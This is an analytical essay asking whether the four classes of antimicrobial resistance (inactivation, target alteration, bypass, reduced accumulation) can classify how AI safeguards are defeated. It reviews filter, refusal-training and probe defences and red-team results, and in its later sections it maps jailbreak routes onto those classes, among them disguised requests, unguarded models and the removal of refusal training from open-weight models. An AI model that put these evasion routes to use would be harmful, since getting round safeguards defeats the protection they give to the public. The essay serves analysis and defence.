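# Do the four mechanisms of antimicrobial resistance classify the ways AI safeguards are defeated?

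## What antimicrobial drugs and AI safeguards do

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of a microbe to survive a drug that would ordinarily kill it or stop it growing. Microbes do this in four standard ways: they destroy or chemically change the drug, alter the part of themselves that it attacks, use another route to do the job it blocks, or keep it from building up inside them. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a similar problem. They add safeguards to stop a model from giving harmful help, and some users find ways past them. The carry-over view is that all four classes of microbial resistance have counterparts among the ways those safeguards fail. Judging this view requires knowing what drugs and safeguards do when they work.

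### How a drug stops a microbe

A bacterium's wall is made of a mesh called peptidoglycan, which a set of enzymes stitches together as the cell grows. Penicillin binds to those enzymes and stops them working, so the cell can no longer keep its wall intact. The enzymes are penicillin's drug target, the part of a microbe that a drug binds in order to harm it. Reygaert (2018), in *An overview of the antimicrobial resistance mechanisms of bacteria*, groups drugs by whether they interfere with building the wall, keeping the electrical charge across the cell membrane, making proteins, making DNA and RNA, or running the cell's metabolism. Some drugs, such as sulfonamides, resemble the raw material that a bacterial enzyme uses to make folate and take its place in the enzyme's active site.

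The drug first has to get into the bacterium. Many of the hardest bacteria to treat are Gram-negative, which means they have a second, outer membrane. Penicillin and its relatives cross that membrane through protein channels called porins (Tabcheh, Vergalli and colleagues, 2023, *Rejuvenating the Activity of Usual Antibiotics on Resistant Gram-Negative Bacteria*), and a bacterium with fewer or narrower channels admits less of the drug. The drug also has to reach the infection and stay concentrated enough for long enough. The 2025 review *Enhancing antibiotic therapy through comprehensive pharmacokinetic/pharmacodynamic principles* lists this condition alongside penetration of the cell wall. The drug then has to bind to its target, which depends on how well the two fit.

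The job a drug blocks must also matter to the microbe. Another 2025 review, *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*, describes an ideal target as one that the microbe needs to grow or survive, that the drug can reach, and that the microbe cannot easily mutate or work around. It also helps if human cells have nothing closely like the target, because the drug then spares the patient. Some useful drugs only stop microbes from growing and leave the immune system to clear them.

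Laboratories measure resistance by the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. *The Minimum Inhibitory Concentration of Antibiotics* (Kowalska-Krochmal and Dudek-Wicher, 2021) defines it as the lowest concentration of a drug that completely prevents visible growth of a strain under strictly controlled laboratory conditions. A higher MIC means that it takes more of the drug to stop the strain growing. To decide whether the strain counts as resistant, the laboratory compares its MIC with a clinical breakpoint, a threshold that expert committees set after considering doses, how the drug behaves in the body and how patients fare. The European and American committees sometimes set different breakpoints, so the same MIC can count as resistant on one continent and susceptible on the other. The breakpoint is also usually slightly above the highest MIC typical of strains with no resistance mechanism.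 A strain can therefore have a resistance mechanism and still count as susceptible, because the drug still cures the patient.

The MIC also does not identify the mechanism of resistance, which matters for any comparison with AI. A strain that destroys a drug and a strain that pumps it out may have the same MIC, and telling them apart takes a different kind of test.

### One request's path through the safeguards

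*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, sorts the defences into five types by where they act: pre-filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, intra-process defences and post-filters. Suppose someone asks a system that has all five for help with something dangerous.

A request first reaches the input filter, or pre-filter. A filter, which developers also call a classifier, is a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It is often a language model itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built theirs by writing a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, having a model generate examples of each, and training the filter on the examples. An input filter runs before there is an answer, so it has to predict what the answer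 would contain from the wording of the request alone.

If the request passes, the main model receives it together with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The system prompt is only text in the model's input. It cannot inspect or block requests itself, so it protects only to the extent that the model follows it.

The next safeguard is the model's own training, which developers completed long before the request arrived. In refusal training, they teach a model to decline harmful requests, first by giving it examples of good refusals to imitate and then by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, classes this as a model-level safeguard because it changes the model's parameters. It classes filters, which leave the parameters unchanged, as system-level. Unlike the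 input filter, the model has to interpret the request well enough to answer it. It can refuse, answer, or answer in part. According to the brief, the main weakness of refusal training is that it changes behaviour near the surface and leaves the underlying capability in place.

While the model writes its answer, one word-fragment (token) at a time, intra-process defences watch or steer the computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, use a linear probe, which is about the simplest such device. At each token it computes

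*p* = σ(*W*·ψ + *b*)

where ψ is the model's internal activity at that point, *W* is a learned set of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. During training they average the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one stray spike does not condemn a whole answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already produced the activity that it reads. It also picks up signals that a filter reading only the words tends to miss, and the two together did better than either alone. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build one. A company that rents a model through an interface has to make do with what goes in and what comes out.

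The last safeguard is the post-filter, or output filter. The one that Sharma and colleagues built estimates at every token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. Unlike the input filter, it examines the answer itself. In its original form it did not also receive the user's question, and some answers look harmless without it.

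Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the question. They had people attack both designs and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. The counts are small, the two systems guarded different models, and the exchange classifier was a larger model than the output filter it replaced. Still, the result fits the explanation that a filter can judge only the text it receives.

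Filters have side effects, as drugs do. Developers choose the threshold, and a strict one blocks harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues report that their later, more practical filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic has sometimes deliberately chosen stricter filtering. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

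Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside its filters and safety training, but these two do not fit neatly into the five stages. Access controls determine who may use a model, and offline monitoring checks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

### Jailbreaks, and which safeguard they defeat

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In Xu and colleagues' more precise definition, an attacker takes a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse and applies a transformation *T* to it. The model then produces a response *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)), and the jailbreak succeeds if *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares *R* with the original request, not the transformed one, because the transformation may have hidden what the attacker wanted. Under this definition, a harmful request that the model would have answered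 anyway is a gap in the safeguards rather than a jailbreak. The survey covers only attacks through the prompt, so it excludes attacks that retrain the model.

Many jailbreaks unblock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues count a technique as universal only if it reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed and specific information. They require this because a novice attempting something dangerous needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works only now and then is of little use. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak against an early version of their filters, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The participants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions.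 After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

"Getting past the safeguards" can mean at least two things. Attackers defeat a filter when it classifies harmful text as harmless, although the main model may still refuse the request. They defeat refusal training when the model complies with a harmful request, but a filter may still block the answer. If a system has both safeguards, attackers must defeat both on the same request to get a harmful answer.

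A model can be separated from its filters. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity filters lifted and was for a small group of approved organisations. When a filter flagged a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic could also adjust the filters after launch, and a later update made the biology filter flag far fewer harmless requests. When researchers at Amazon reported a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming work more often.

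Sharma and colleagues tested a model with and without filters on a set of jailbreak attempts held back from training. The model refused 14% of the attempts without filters, and the system refused over 95% with them. Every item in the set was an attempt to get around refusal, so the 14% doesn't measure how the model treats a plainly worded harmful request. The results do suggest that most of the protection against deliberate attempts came from the filters.

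During the earlier trial, in which 405 people attacked the first version of the filters, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers then found that the output filter had correctly flagged the answer, but harmful text still got out because their own software delivered up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, and 20 of the 28 earlier studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed used no other measure of attacks. Two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and need different defences, but the rates do not show this. The minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) has the same limitation, which is why a classification of mechanisms is useful in both fields.

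### What a borrowed classification has to do

Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) separates two kinds of relation in an analogy between fields. Horizontal relations are similarities between items in different fields, such as an echo and a reflection. Vertical relations hold within a field, and the ones that matter are causal, such as the relation between an echo and what produces it. For Hesse, an analogy supports a prediction only if the similarities are tied to the same pattern of causes in both fields.

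The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a similar view by studying how people reason. In "Structure-Mapping" (1983), Gentner pointed out that people who compare an atom to the solar system carry over a relation, a small body revolving around a larger one that attracts it, and don't conclude that the nucleus is hot and yellow. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated matches. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turns this into something closer to a procedure, which is to state exactly which relation in the familiar field is supposed to carry over, then look for any known difference that would stop it holding in the new one.

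A sound mapping between antimicrobial drugs and AI safeguards has to match their roles before it matches the ways of resisting them. The safeguard corresponds to the drug, and producing harmful help corresponds to the microbial function that the drug blocks. An AI system's input filter and a Gram-negative bacterium's outer membrane both keep things out, but their roles are opposite because the membrane protects the microbe from the drug, while the filter is itself a safeguard and so corresponds to the drug.

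A classification taken from microbiology must then pass three tests. First, it has to separate cases, so that two informed people looking at the same failure would put it in the same class, using evidence they can get. This is hard when an attack fits several categories. Xu and colleagues, who sort attacks by other criteria, assign such an attack to its "dominant mechanism", which helps only if one can tell which mechanism dominates.

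The classification also has to cover the known failures without stretching any class until it means very little. The text that got out after a correct flag is hard to place. A microbial class with no known AI members would also count against the match.

The last test is whether the class points to a remedy, and this is where Hesse's causal relations become useful. In medicine, the class often points directly to one. Some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys amoxicillin, a relative of penicillin. Doctors can add clavulanic acid, which, as Tabcheh and colleagues describe, blocks the enzyme and lets the amoxicillin work again. Blocking the enzyme does not help when the drug's target has changed so that amoxicillin no longer fits it. For the carry-over view to be useful in the same way, a developer would have to be able to tell from the class of a safeguard failure whether to retrain the filter,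 retrain the model, or change the information available to one of them.

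## The four ways microbes resist drugs, and where the classes blur

*Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era* (Prakash, Saini and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways resistance can interrupt a drug's action into four classes: inactivation, target alteration, bypass and reduced accumulation. Three questions help to tell the classes apart: what has happened to the drug, what has happened to the target, and what now does the job that the drug should have stopped. All three have clear answers in the textbook cases, but in several other cases, some of them medically important, at least one does not.

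### Inactivation

Chemists call penicillin and its relatives beta-lactams, after the four-sided ring at the core of each molecule. Some bacteria make enzymes called beta-lactamases, which break open that ring. Reygaert explains that the drug can then no longer bind to the enzymes that build the cell wall. Those enzymes are unchanged and keep building the wall.

Some beta-lactamases cut the drug's ring using serine, one of the enzyme's own amino acids, while others, such as NDM-1, use zinc. They share a class because they all make the drug useless, so the class describes the outcome but little of the chemistry.

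Other enzymes attach a small group of atoms to the drug without breaking it apart. Aminoglycosides, such as gentamicin, work by binding to the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. One bacterial enzyme adds an acetyl group to gentamicin, and another adds a phosphate group to related drugs. The modified drug no longer binds properly to the ribosome. Prakash and colleagues describe such enzymes as the main form of resistance to aminoglycosides.

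A bacterium that destroys a drug also reduces the amount of it nearby. Sun (2025), in *Emerging antibiotic resistance by various novel proteins/enzymes*, notes that this can protect neighbouring bacteria that have no resistance of their own.

### Target alteration

Quinolone drugs such as ciprofloxacin bind to two related enzymes, DNA gyrase and topoisomerase IV, which bacteria need to manage the coiling of their DNA when they copy it. The drug traps the enzyme on DNA that the enzyme has just cut. A mutation in the gene for gyrase can change a single amino acid where the drug binds, so that the drug binds less tightly. The drug is still intact and inside the cell, and the enzyme still works, though sometimes more slowly.

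According to Prakash and colleagues, resistance of this kind is strongest in bacteria with mutations in both gyrase and topoisomerase IV. This makes sense if the drug can still do damage through one enzyme when only the other has mutated.

Bacteria can also alter a target without mutating the genes that encode it. Erythromycin and other drugs in the macrolide group lodge in the tunnel through which new proteins leave the ribosome. Enzymes called Erm attach methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to one spot on the ribosome's RNA, and these obstruct the drug. *Ribosome Protection Proteins* (Ero, Yan and Gao, 2021) points out that the altered ribosome tends to work less well, so bacteria make Erm only when the drug is present.

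Erm enzymes and the enzymes that disable gentamicin both attach a small chemical group to a larger molecule, but they belong in different classes because Erm enzymes modify the target and the others modify the drug. This distinction is easy to miss, and Sun's review discusses Erm under inactivation in one place and under target modification in another. In both places the enzyme acts on the ribosome, not the drug, so only target modification fits.

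### Bypass

Sulfonamides block dihydropteroate synthase, an enzyme that helps bacteria make folate, a vitamin they need to build DNA. Some bacteria carry an extra gene, such as *sul1* or *sul2*, for a second version of the enzyme that the drug hardly affects. The drug still blocks the original enzyme, but the second version replaces its function, so the cell can make folate again.

Prakash and colleagues give this as their main example of bypass. The substitute enzyme carries out the same chemical reaction as the original. But "bypass" can also mean a larger change. *Structure and function of FusB* (Guo, Peisker and colleagues, 2012) describes this class as an altered metabolic pathway that gets round the inhibition, which suggests a different series of reactions. Much of the later disagreement about bypass comes from the difference between these two senses.

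### Reduced accumulation

A drug can also fail because too little of it builds up inside the cell. A Gram-negative bacterium can keep a drug out by making fewer porins or, as Reygaert adds, by a mutation that changes what the porins let in. When *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, loses the porin OprD, it takes in less of the carbapenems, a group of powerful beta-lactams.

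The other route is efflux, in which the drug gets in and the cell pumps it out. The best-known pump in *Escherichia coli*, AcrAB-TolC, has three parts. AcrB sits in the inner membrane and picks up the drug, TolC forms a channel through the outer membrane, and AcrA links the two. Protons flowing into the cell power the pump. Efflux leaves both the drug and its target inside the cell chemically unchanged.

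One such pump can export many drugs with different structures and targets. Prakash and colleagues list beta-lactams, which attack the cell wall, quinolones, which attack enzymes that handle DNA, and tetracyclines, which attack the ribosome, among the drugs that AcrAB-TolC and a similar pump in *P. aeruginosa* remove. A gyrase mutation, by contrast, helps only against drugs that bind to gyrase. Many bacteria already have such pumps, and become resistant when a change in the genes that control a pump makes them produce more of it. Lost porins and extra pumps also reinforce each other, because pumps can more easily keep up with a drug that enters slowly.

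The table collects the answers to the three questions.

| Class | The drug | The target | What now does the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivation | Destroyed or chemically changed | Unchanged | The original target |
| Target alteration | Intact and present | Changed, so the drug binds poorly | The altered target |
| Bypass | Intact and bound to the original target | Unchanged and still blocked | A substitute or another route |
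| Reduced accumulation | Intact, but too little inside the cell | Unchanged | The original target |

Inactivation and reduced accumulation differ only in what happens to the drug. In both cases the target is normal and works normally, so examining it alone would not show which mechanism caused the resistance.

### Why four?

Reygaert also lists four mechanisms: limiting uptake, modifying the target, inactivating the drug, and efflux. This list splits reduced accumulation into limited uptake and efflux, and omits bypass. The teaching site of RCSB PDB, a public archive of protein structures, gives a third list of four. It groups porins and pumps together, omits bypass, and adds a class for changes that affect the whole cell. Its example is enterococci, bacteria that give their outer surface a positive charge and so repel daptomycin, which is also positively charged when it acts.

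Other reviews list five classes. Terreni, Taccani and Pregnolato (2021), in *New Antibiotics for Multidrug-Resistant Bacterial Strains*, separate reduced entry from efflux and add alternative pathways. Sun also lists five, but with target protection in place of alternative pathways. The four classes in the table are still in current use. Prakash and colleagues use them, as do Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Metabolism‐Based Biomarkers for Rapid Phenotypic Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing*, which calls reduced accumulation "antibiotic exclusion".

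Some of these differences are harmless. Whether entry and efflux count as one class or two, everybody separates lost porins and overactive pumps from the other mechanisms in the same way. Leaving out bypass matters more, because the substitute enzymes then have to go in another class. Reygaert puts them under modification of the target, so that class covers both enzymes that have changed and unchanged enzymes that have a substitute working alongside them.

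The most detailed scheme in wide use belongs to the Comprehensive Antibiotic Resistance Database, or CARD, a catalogue of the genes and mutations behind resistance. Its curators admit an entry only if a published experiment shows that the gene or mutation raises the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC). Alcock, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *CARD 2023*, report eight resistance mechanisms, one more than in 2020. RCSB PDB's page matches its own list against seven of CARD's categories:

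- antibiotic inactivation
- reduced permeability to the antibiotic
- antibiotic efflux
- antibiotic target alteration
- antibiotic target replacement
- antibiotic target protection
- modification to cell morphology, meaning the cell's form

Target replacement is the closest of the seven classes to bypass, which is not listed by name. RCSB PDB describes target replacement as exchanging the target for a less susceptible one that has the same biochemical function. The single class of target alteration is now split into three, and the disputed cases lie at the borders between them.

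CARD also requires each resistance gene or mutation to be labelled with a gene family, a mechanism, a class of drugs and a specific antibiotic. A strain may destroy one drug and pump out another, and a mechanism belongs to a particular gene acting against a particular drug. The extra labels guard against speaking of a strain as if it had one mechanism, which is an easy mistake to make with the shorter lists.

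Even then, a gene may belong to more than one category. *Genome-wide analysis and growth-promoting potential of Burkholderia gladioli YNK-FB0053* (2026) compared one bacterium's genome with CARD and got 638 resistance-related assignments, which the researchers reduced to 72 distinct genes by removing redundancy and overlap. They warn that a single CARD entry may be associated with several drug classes or mechanisms, so the totals for each mechanism do not count separate genes. The extra categories also do not cover every gene. *Genome-centric analyses of 165 metagenomes show that mobile genetic elements are crucial* (2024), a study of bacteria in sewage and wastewater, used CARD's categories and left the mechanism of seven resistance genes undefined.

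### Substitute enzymes: alteration or bypass?

MRSA, or methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, is among the best-known resistant bacteria, but reviewers disagree about which class its resistance belongs to. Beta-lactams block the enzymes that the bacterium normally uses to build its cell wall. MRSA has an additional wall-building enzyme, PBP2a, which it makes from an acquired gene, *mecA*. Beta-lactams bind to PBP2a only weakly, so it keeps building the wall while the drug is present.

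Prakash and colleagues, Reygaert, Sun, and Terreni and colleagues classify MRSA's resistance through PBP2a as a change to the target. Yu and colleagues classify it as bypass, describing PBP2a as an alternative enzyme that makes the original target redundant. They agree on the biochemistry but differ on what "the target" refers to. If it refers to a type of enzyme, the target has changed, because MRSA has a new version that the drug cannot bind effectively. If it refers to the particular enzymes the drug binds, the target is unchanged, because those enzymes are still blocked and PBP2a performs their function.

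PBP2a is a case of bypass under the table's definitions, because the drug still blocks the original target. This reading also keeps similar cases together, whereas several reviews separate them. Prakash and colleagues put the *sul* genes under bypass and *mecA* under target alteration, although each is an acquired gene for a version of an enzyme that the drug barely affects. Terreni and colleagues likewise put sulfonamide resistance under alternative pathways and MRSA under target changes. Prakash and colleagues also put mutations in the bacterium's own dihydropteroate synthase under bypass, although a mutated enzyme is a very clear example of an altered target.

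The type of drug probably explains the classification. Sulfonamides block a metabolic pathway, so resistance to them is called "metabolic bypass", whatever form it takes. Beta-lactams block the building of a structure, so resistance to them seems to belong more with changes to the drug's target. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern better than any difference in mechanism does.

Trimethoprim resistance is also hard to classify. The drug blocks dihydrofolate reductase, which acts later in the folate pathway than the enzyme sulfonamides block. A bacterium can become resistant by mutating its own version of the enzyme or by acquiring one of the *dfrA* genes, which encode versions that trimethoprim inhibits poorly. By the table's questions, the mutation is target alteration and the acquired gene is bypass. Reygaert classes resistant versions of the enzyme as target modification, whether the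 bacterium has mutated its enzyme or overproduces a resistant one. Yu and colleagues list alternative versions of the enzyme, mutations in it, and "metabolic bypass" through a greater flow of material along the folate pathway as three separate items. They therefore seem not to count a substitute enzyme as bypass for trimethoprim, although they do for MRSA.

These inconsistencies can affect published counts. In *High-Risk ExPEC from Commensal Phylogroup A*, Ren, Qin and colleagues (2026) used CARD to analyse a strain of *E. coli* from a calf with a brain infection. They found 63 resistance genes and reported that these worked through four mechanisms: 36 through efflux, 14 through inactivation, eight through target alteration and three through reduced permeability. These counts add up to 61, which is also the total used to calculate the 59% share for efflux, and Ren and colleagues do not account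 for the other two genes. The obvious candidates are *sul2* and *dfrA14*, which the strain carried, because both encode substitute enzymes and target replacement is not among the four mechanisms in the paper.

Vancomycin resistance also involves a substitute, but sources disagree on how to classify it. Vancomycin binds to the end of a cell-wall building block, where two units of the amino acid alanine sit side by side. Resistant enterococci make building blocks that end in something else, usually a unit of lactate, to which vancomycin binds poorly. Prakash and colleagues call this bypass, Reygaert and Sun call it modification of the target, and RCSB PDB calls it substitution. RCSB PDB also says that the resistant bacteria have completely replaced the final alanine. If so, no blocked original remains to bypass, and target alteration is the better fit.

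One test for a borrowed classification was that two informed people should put the same failure in the same class. Microbiologists fail this test for PBP2a, even though they agree about what the enzyme, the gene and the drug each do. The classes still have some use, because the three questions have definite answers even when the labels are disputed. But the label "bypass" is not very informative by itself, so anyone who applies it to an AI safeguard has to say which part of the safeguard stays in force and what does the job instead.

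### Target protection

Tetracycline stops a bacterium from making proteins by occupying a site on the ribosome where the next amino acid should arrive. Some bacteria make a protein called TetM, which resembles one of the ribosome's normal helper proteins and binds to the same region. According to Ero and colleagues, part of TetM seems to reach into the drug's binding site and push the tetracycline out. TetM then appears to use a molecule of cellular fuel to detach from the ribosome, allowing protein-making to resume.

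TetM does not fit any row of the table well. Target alteration is the nearest, and both Prakash and colleagues and Reygaert put it there. It is not inactivation, because the drug is intact. Nor is it reduced accumulation, because the cell has not lowered the level of the drug, although the original target is unchanged and still works, as it does when a pump removes the drug. It is not bypass, because there is no substitute for the target. Prakash and colleagues can count TetM as target alteration because their definition covers any loss of binding that comes from mutations, acquired genes or protective proteins. Read literally, that definition would also include the *sul* genes.

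Ero and colleagues argue for keeping protection separate from alteration because protection makes no permanent change to the target. The protective protein has to bind the target repeatedly or stay in contact with it. If Erm were removed, a ribosome it had already methylated would stay resistant, whereas a ribosome that lost TetM would soon be as vulnerable as any other. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because they also think TetM may leave the binding site in a slightly different shape for a while, which would make it harder for the drug to return.

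Two other protein families do something similar. Qnr proteins are shaped like DNA and give low-level resistance to quinolones. How they work is less settled. Guo and colleagues cite a suggestion that Qnr proteins destabilise the trapped complex of enzyme, DNA and drug, releasing the drug. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Bacterial Resistance and Countermeasures* (2025) says instead that they keep the enzymes from binding to DNA, leaving the drug fewer places to attach.

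The third example, FusB, protects *S. aureus* against fusidic acid. The drug traps elongation factor G, a protein that helps move the ribosome along messenger RNA, on the ribosome. Guo and colleagues determined FusB's structure and tested it on purified parts of the protein-making machinery. With fusidic acid present, adding FusB raised protein output up to four- or fivefold. The drug had completely stopped ribosomes from coming apart for reuse, and FusB restarted this step at about an eighth of its normal speed. They proposed that FusB either helps the elongation factor separate from the ribosome or prevents the drug from locking the two together. Tomlinson, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *A target-protection mechanism of antibiotic resistance at atomic resolution*, later showed in detail how FusB binds to the elongation factor and changes its shape and movement.

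In 2012, Guo and colleagues reviewed the four common mechanisms and wrote that they knew of "very few examples in the literature" that fell outside them. They suggested that TetM and Qnr might share a fifth general mechanism, in which a protein binds to the target and makes the drug leave it faster. If FusB worked in a similar way, it would belong there too.

Their remark was fair at the time but is now outdated. Sun writes that tetracycline resistance was for many years the only clearly documented example of target protection, and that people often regarded it as an oddity of little medical importance. Sun now says that target protection does not fit the basic categories and plays a vital part in resistance that matters to patients. Ero and colleagues say it can cause resistance to the vast majority of medically relevant drugs that block protein synthesis. The 2026 review *Advancements in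 Technologies Targeting Horizontal Gene Transfer* treats it as separate from target modification, as CARD does.

Part of this growth came from reclassifying known cases. The ABC-F proteins give resistance to several groups of drugs that act on the ribosome, including macrolides. They are related to well-known efflux pumps, and for years researchers disputed whether they were pumps themselves. In *The ABC of Ribosome-Related Antibiotic Resistance*, a commentary on experiments by Sharkey and coworkers, Wilson (2016) considered the new evidence strong that these proteins bind to the ribosome and displace the drug. The exceptions had seemed rare partly because some had been classed as efflux pumps based on this relationship.

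BceAB, which protects bacteria against bacitracin, has also been classified in two ways. Sun's review first describes it as an efflux pump and later as a target protector. Newer work suggests that BceAB acts on the drug and its target while they are bound, and frees the target.

Reviewers have since divided target protection into three types, summarized in *Antibiotic adjuvants* (2023). In the first, the protein pushes the drug out directly, as TetM does. In the second, it changes the target's shape so that the drug falls off. In the third, it changes the target so that the target works even with the drug attached. *The Mechanism of Bacterial Resistance and Potential Bacteriostatic Strategies* (2022) gives the ABC-F proteins as examples of the second type and links the third with resistance to fusidic acid. The third type is the hardest to fit into a scheme of four classes, because in every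 row of the table a target stops working once the drug binds to it.

New reviews still use the four-class list, which is easy to teach and covers most of the familiar cases. Yu and colleagues, for example, name protection proteins among the causes of resistance to tetracyclines and quinolones, but none of their four classes includes them. This gap is a problem for the view that the scheme carries over to AI safeguards, since a scheme that does not quite cover its own field cannot be expected to cover another completely.

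### How a microbe comes to be resistant

A resistance mechanism is the way a microbe survives a drug. Microbiologists describe the origin of the resistance separately, along two further axes.

The first runs from intrinsic to acquired. Resistance is intrinsic if a whole species shares it, whether or not its members have ever been exposed to the drug. For example, Gram-negative bacteria are intrinsically resistant to vancomycin because their outer membrane keeps it out. Reygaert places induced resistance between the two ends. In this case, a species already has the necessary genes but expresses them enough to resist the drug only after exposure to it. Acquired resistance appears in some members of an otherwise susceptible species.

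The second axis divides acquired resistance by whether it arose through mutation or gene transfer. Mutations arise about once in every million to billion cell divisions, according to Galgano, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Acquired Bacterial Resistance to Antibiotics and Resistance Genes*, and most harm the cell. Gene transfer can give a bacterium a working resistance gene without the wait for a mutation. The gene can come from another bacterium, often on a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that passes between cells), from loose DNA in the surroundings, or from a virus that infects bacteria. Prakash and colleagues report that in worldwide epidemics of resistance, transfer often outpaces new mutation.

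Neither axis lines up with the four classes. Some bacteria have always had a beta-lactamase gene on their chromosome, and others have acquired one on a plasmid, but the enzyme opens the drug's ring in both. Resistance to quinolones can come from three mechanisms with different origins: a mutation in gyrase, an acquired *qnr* gene, or increased production of a pump the bacterium already had.

With trimethoprim, the origin of resistance does seem to predict its class, since a mutation alters the target and an acquired *dfrA* gene bypasses it. But an acquired gene doesn't always mean bypass. Bacteria can acquire the gene for Erm from one another, and this enzyme alters the existing target.

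Intrinsic resistance also includes a case that fits none of the four classes. *Mycoplasma* bacteria have no cell wall, so they lack the target of drugs that block wall synthesis. Reygaert mentions them under limited uptake, but uptake plays no part in their resistance. The drug stays intact, and the bacteria have not altered or bypassed a target.

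## The case that all four carry over to AI safeguards

The boundaries between the four classes are blurred, but the classes follow from how drugs work. A drug has to stay intact, build up where it acts, bind to its target and block something the microbe needs. Inactivation, reduced accumulation, target alteration and bypass respectively prevent these four conditions from being met.

The best argument that all four mechanisms carry over is that the conditions a drug needs to work are not specific to chemistry. An AI safeguard also has to be in place, have enough influence on the system's answer, recognise what it should stop, and cover every route to the harmful result. If it depends on the same four conditions, it should fail in the same four ways. A burglar alarm depends on much the same conditions, so the match may come more from what blocking requires in general than from anything special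 about microbes. The classes would then be less distinctive, but they would apply just as well.

Nobody appears to have published a defence of the full four-way mapping, so the case for it has to draw on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes. Earlier comparisons of antibiotic resistance with AI address other questions. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, antibiotic resistance, and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk*, compares early efforts to prevent resistance, which Fleming warned about in 1945, with present efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) comes closer. It compares AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a code editor, to colonies of bacteria, but the lessons it draws are about how resistance arises and spreads rather than its mechanisms.

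### Casting the parts

The mapping works best when the safeguard is the drug and the harmful request is the microbe. The request "survives" if the system fulfils it. The drug's target is the feature of the request that the safeguard detects, such as its subject or apparent purpose. The drug's concentration corresponds to the safeguard's influence at the point where the system decides what to do.

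The recognisable subject of a request resembles a drug target, even if the comparison looks forced, because both are hard to do without. A bacterium needs DNA gyrase, so it cannot resist ciprofloxacin by getting rid of the enzyme. It has to change the enzyme just enough to weaken the drug's binding. Someone who disguises a request faces a similar limit, because a model that cannot work out what the request is about cannot give a useful answer. Hesse and Gentner both asked for connected relations of this kind in an analogy, and this one is the best reason to think the mapping is more than a matching of labels.

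A harmless example shows all four classes at work. A reading club runs a chatbot for discussing the month's novel, and the organiser instructs it not to reveal the ending. The instruction is the drug, a member's question about how the book ends is the microbe, and the target is whatever marks the question as being about the ending. Ordinarily the chatbot declines to answer. A member might still learn the ending in any of these ways:

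| Class | What happens at the club | The instruction | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivation | Someone with access to the settings deletes the instruction | Gone | Asked plainly, and answered |
| Target alteration | A member asks in terms that the chatbot does not recognise as being about the ending | In place | Reworded, and answered |
| Bypass | A member asks another chatbot that has no such instruction, or works the ending out from answers to permitted questions | In place and still effective | Still refused when asked plainly |
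| Reduced accumulation | The discussion runs on for weeks, and an instruction given once at the start no longer has much effect | Intact, but too weak by now | Asked plainly, and answered |

The pattern is the same as for drugs, including the difficulty of telling two of the mechanisms apart. Inactivation and reduced accumulation look alike from the outside because in both cases a plain question gets a plain answer. The organiser would have to check the settings to know which had occurred, much as a laboratory needs more than the minimum inhibitory concentration to identify a resistance mechanism.

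### Removing the safeguard

The clearest real case of inactivation involves models with public weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Whoever runs it writes the system prompt and can leave out the filters, which are separate programs. The download includes only the safeguards that training has built into the weights.

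Safeguards trained into a model are not secure either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training can undo safety training when it is designed to do so, and that refusal training may be less robust in models with public weights and in models that a company lets its customers train further. Modest effort may also be enough, it says, to reverse "unlearning", a technique that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse.

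A model without its refusal training answers plainly worded harmful requests, so users do not have to disguise them or look for another route. Similarly, a bacterium that has destroyed penicillin needs no special enzymes to build its wall. Bacteria that destroy a drug can also shield their neighbours, just as a person who strips a model of its refusal training can publish the altered copy for people who could not have removed the training themselves.

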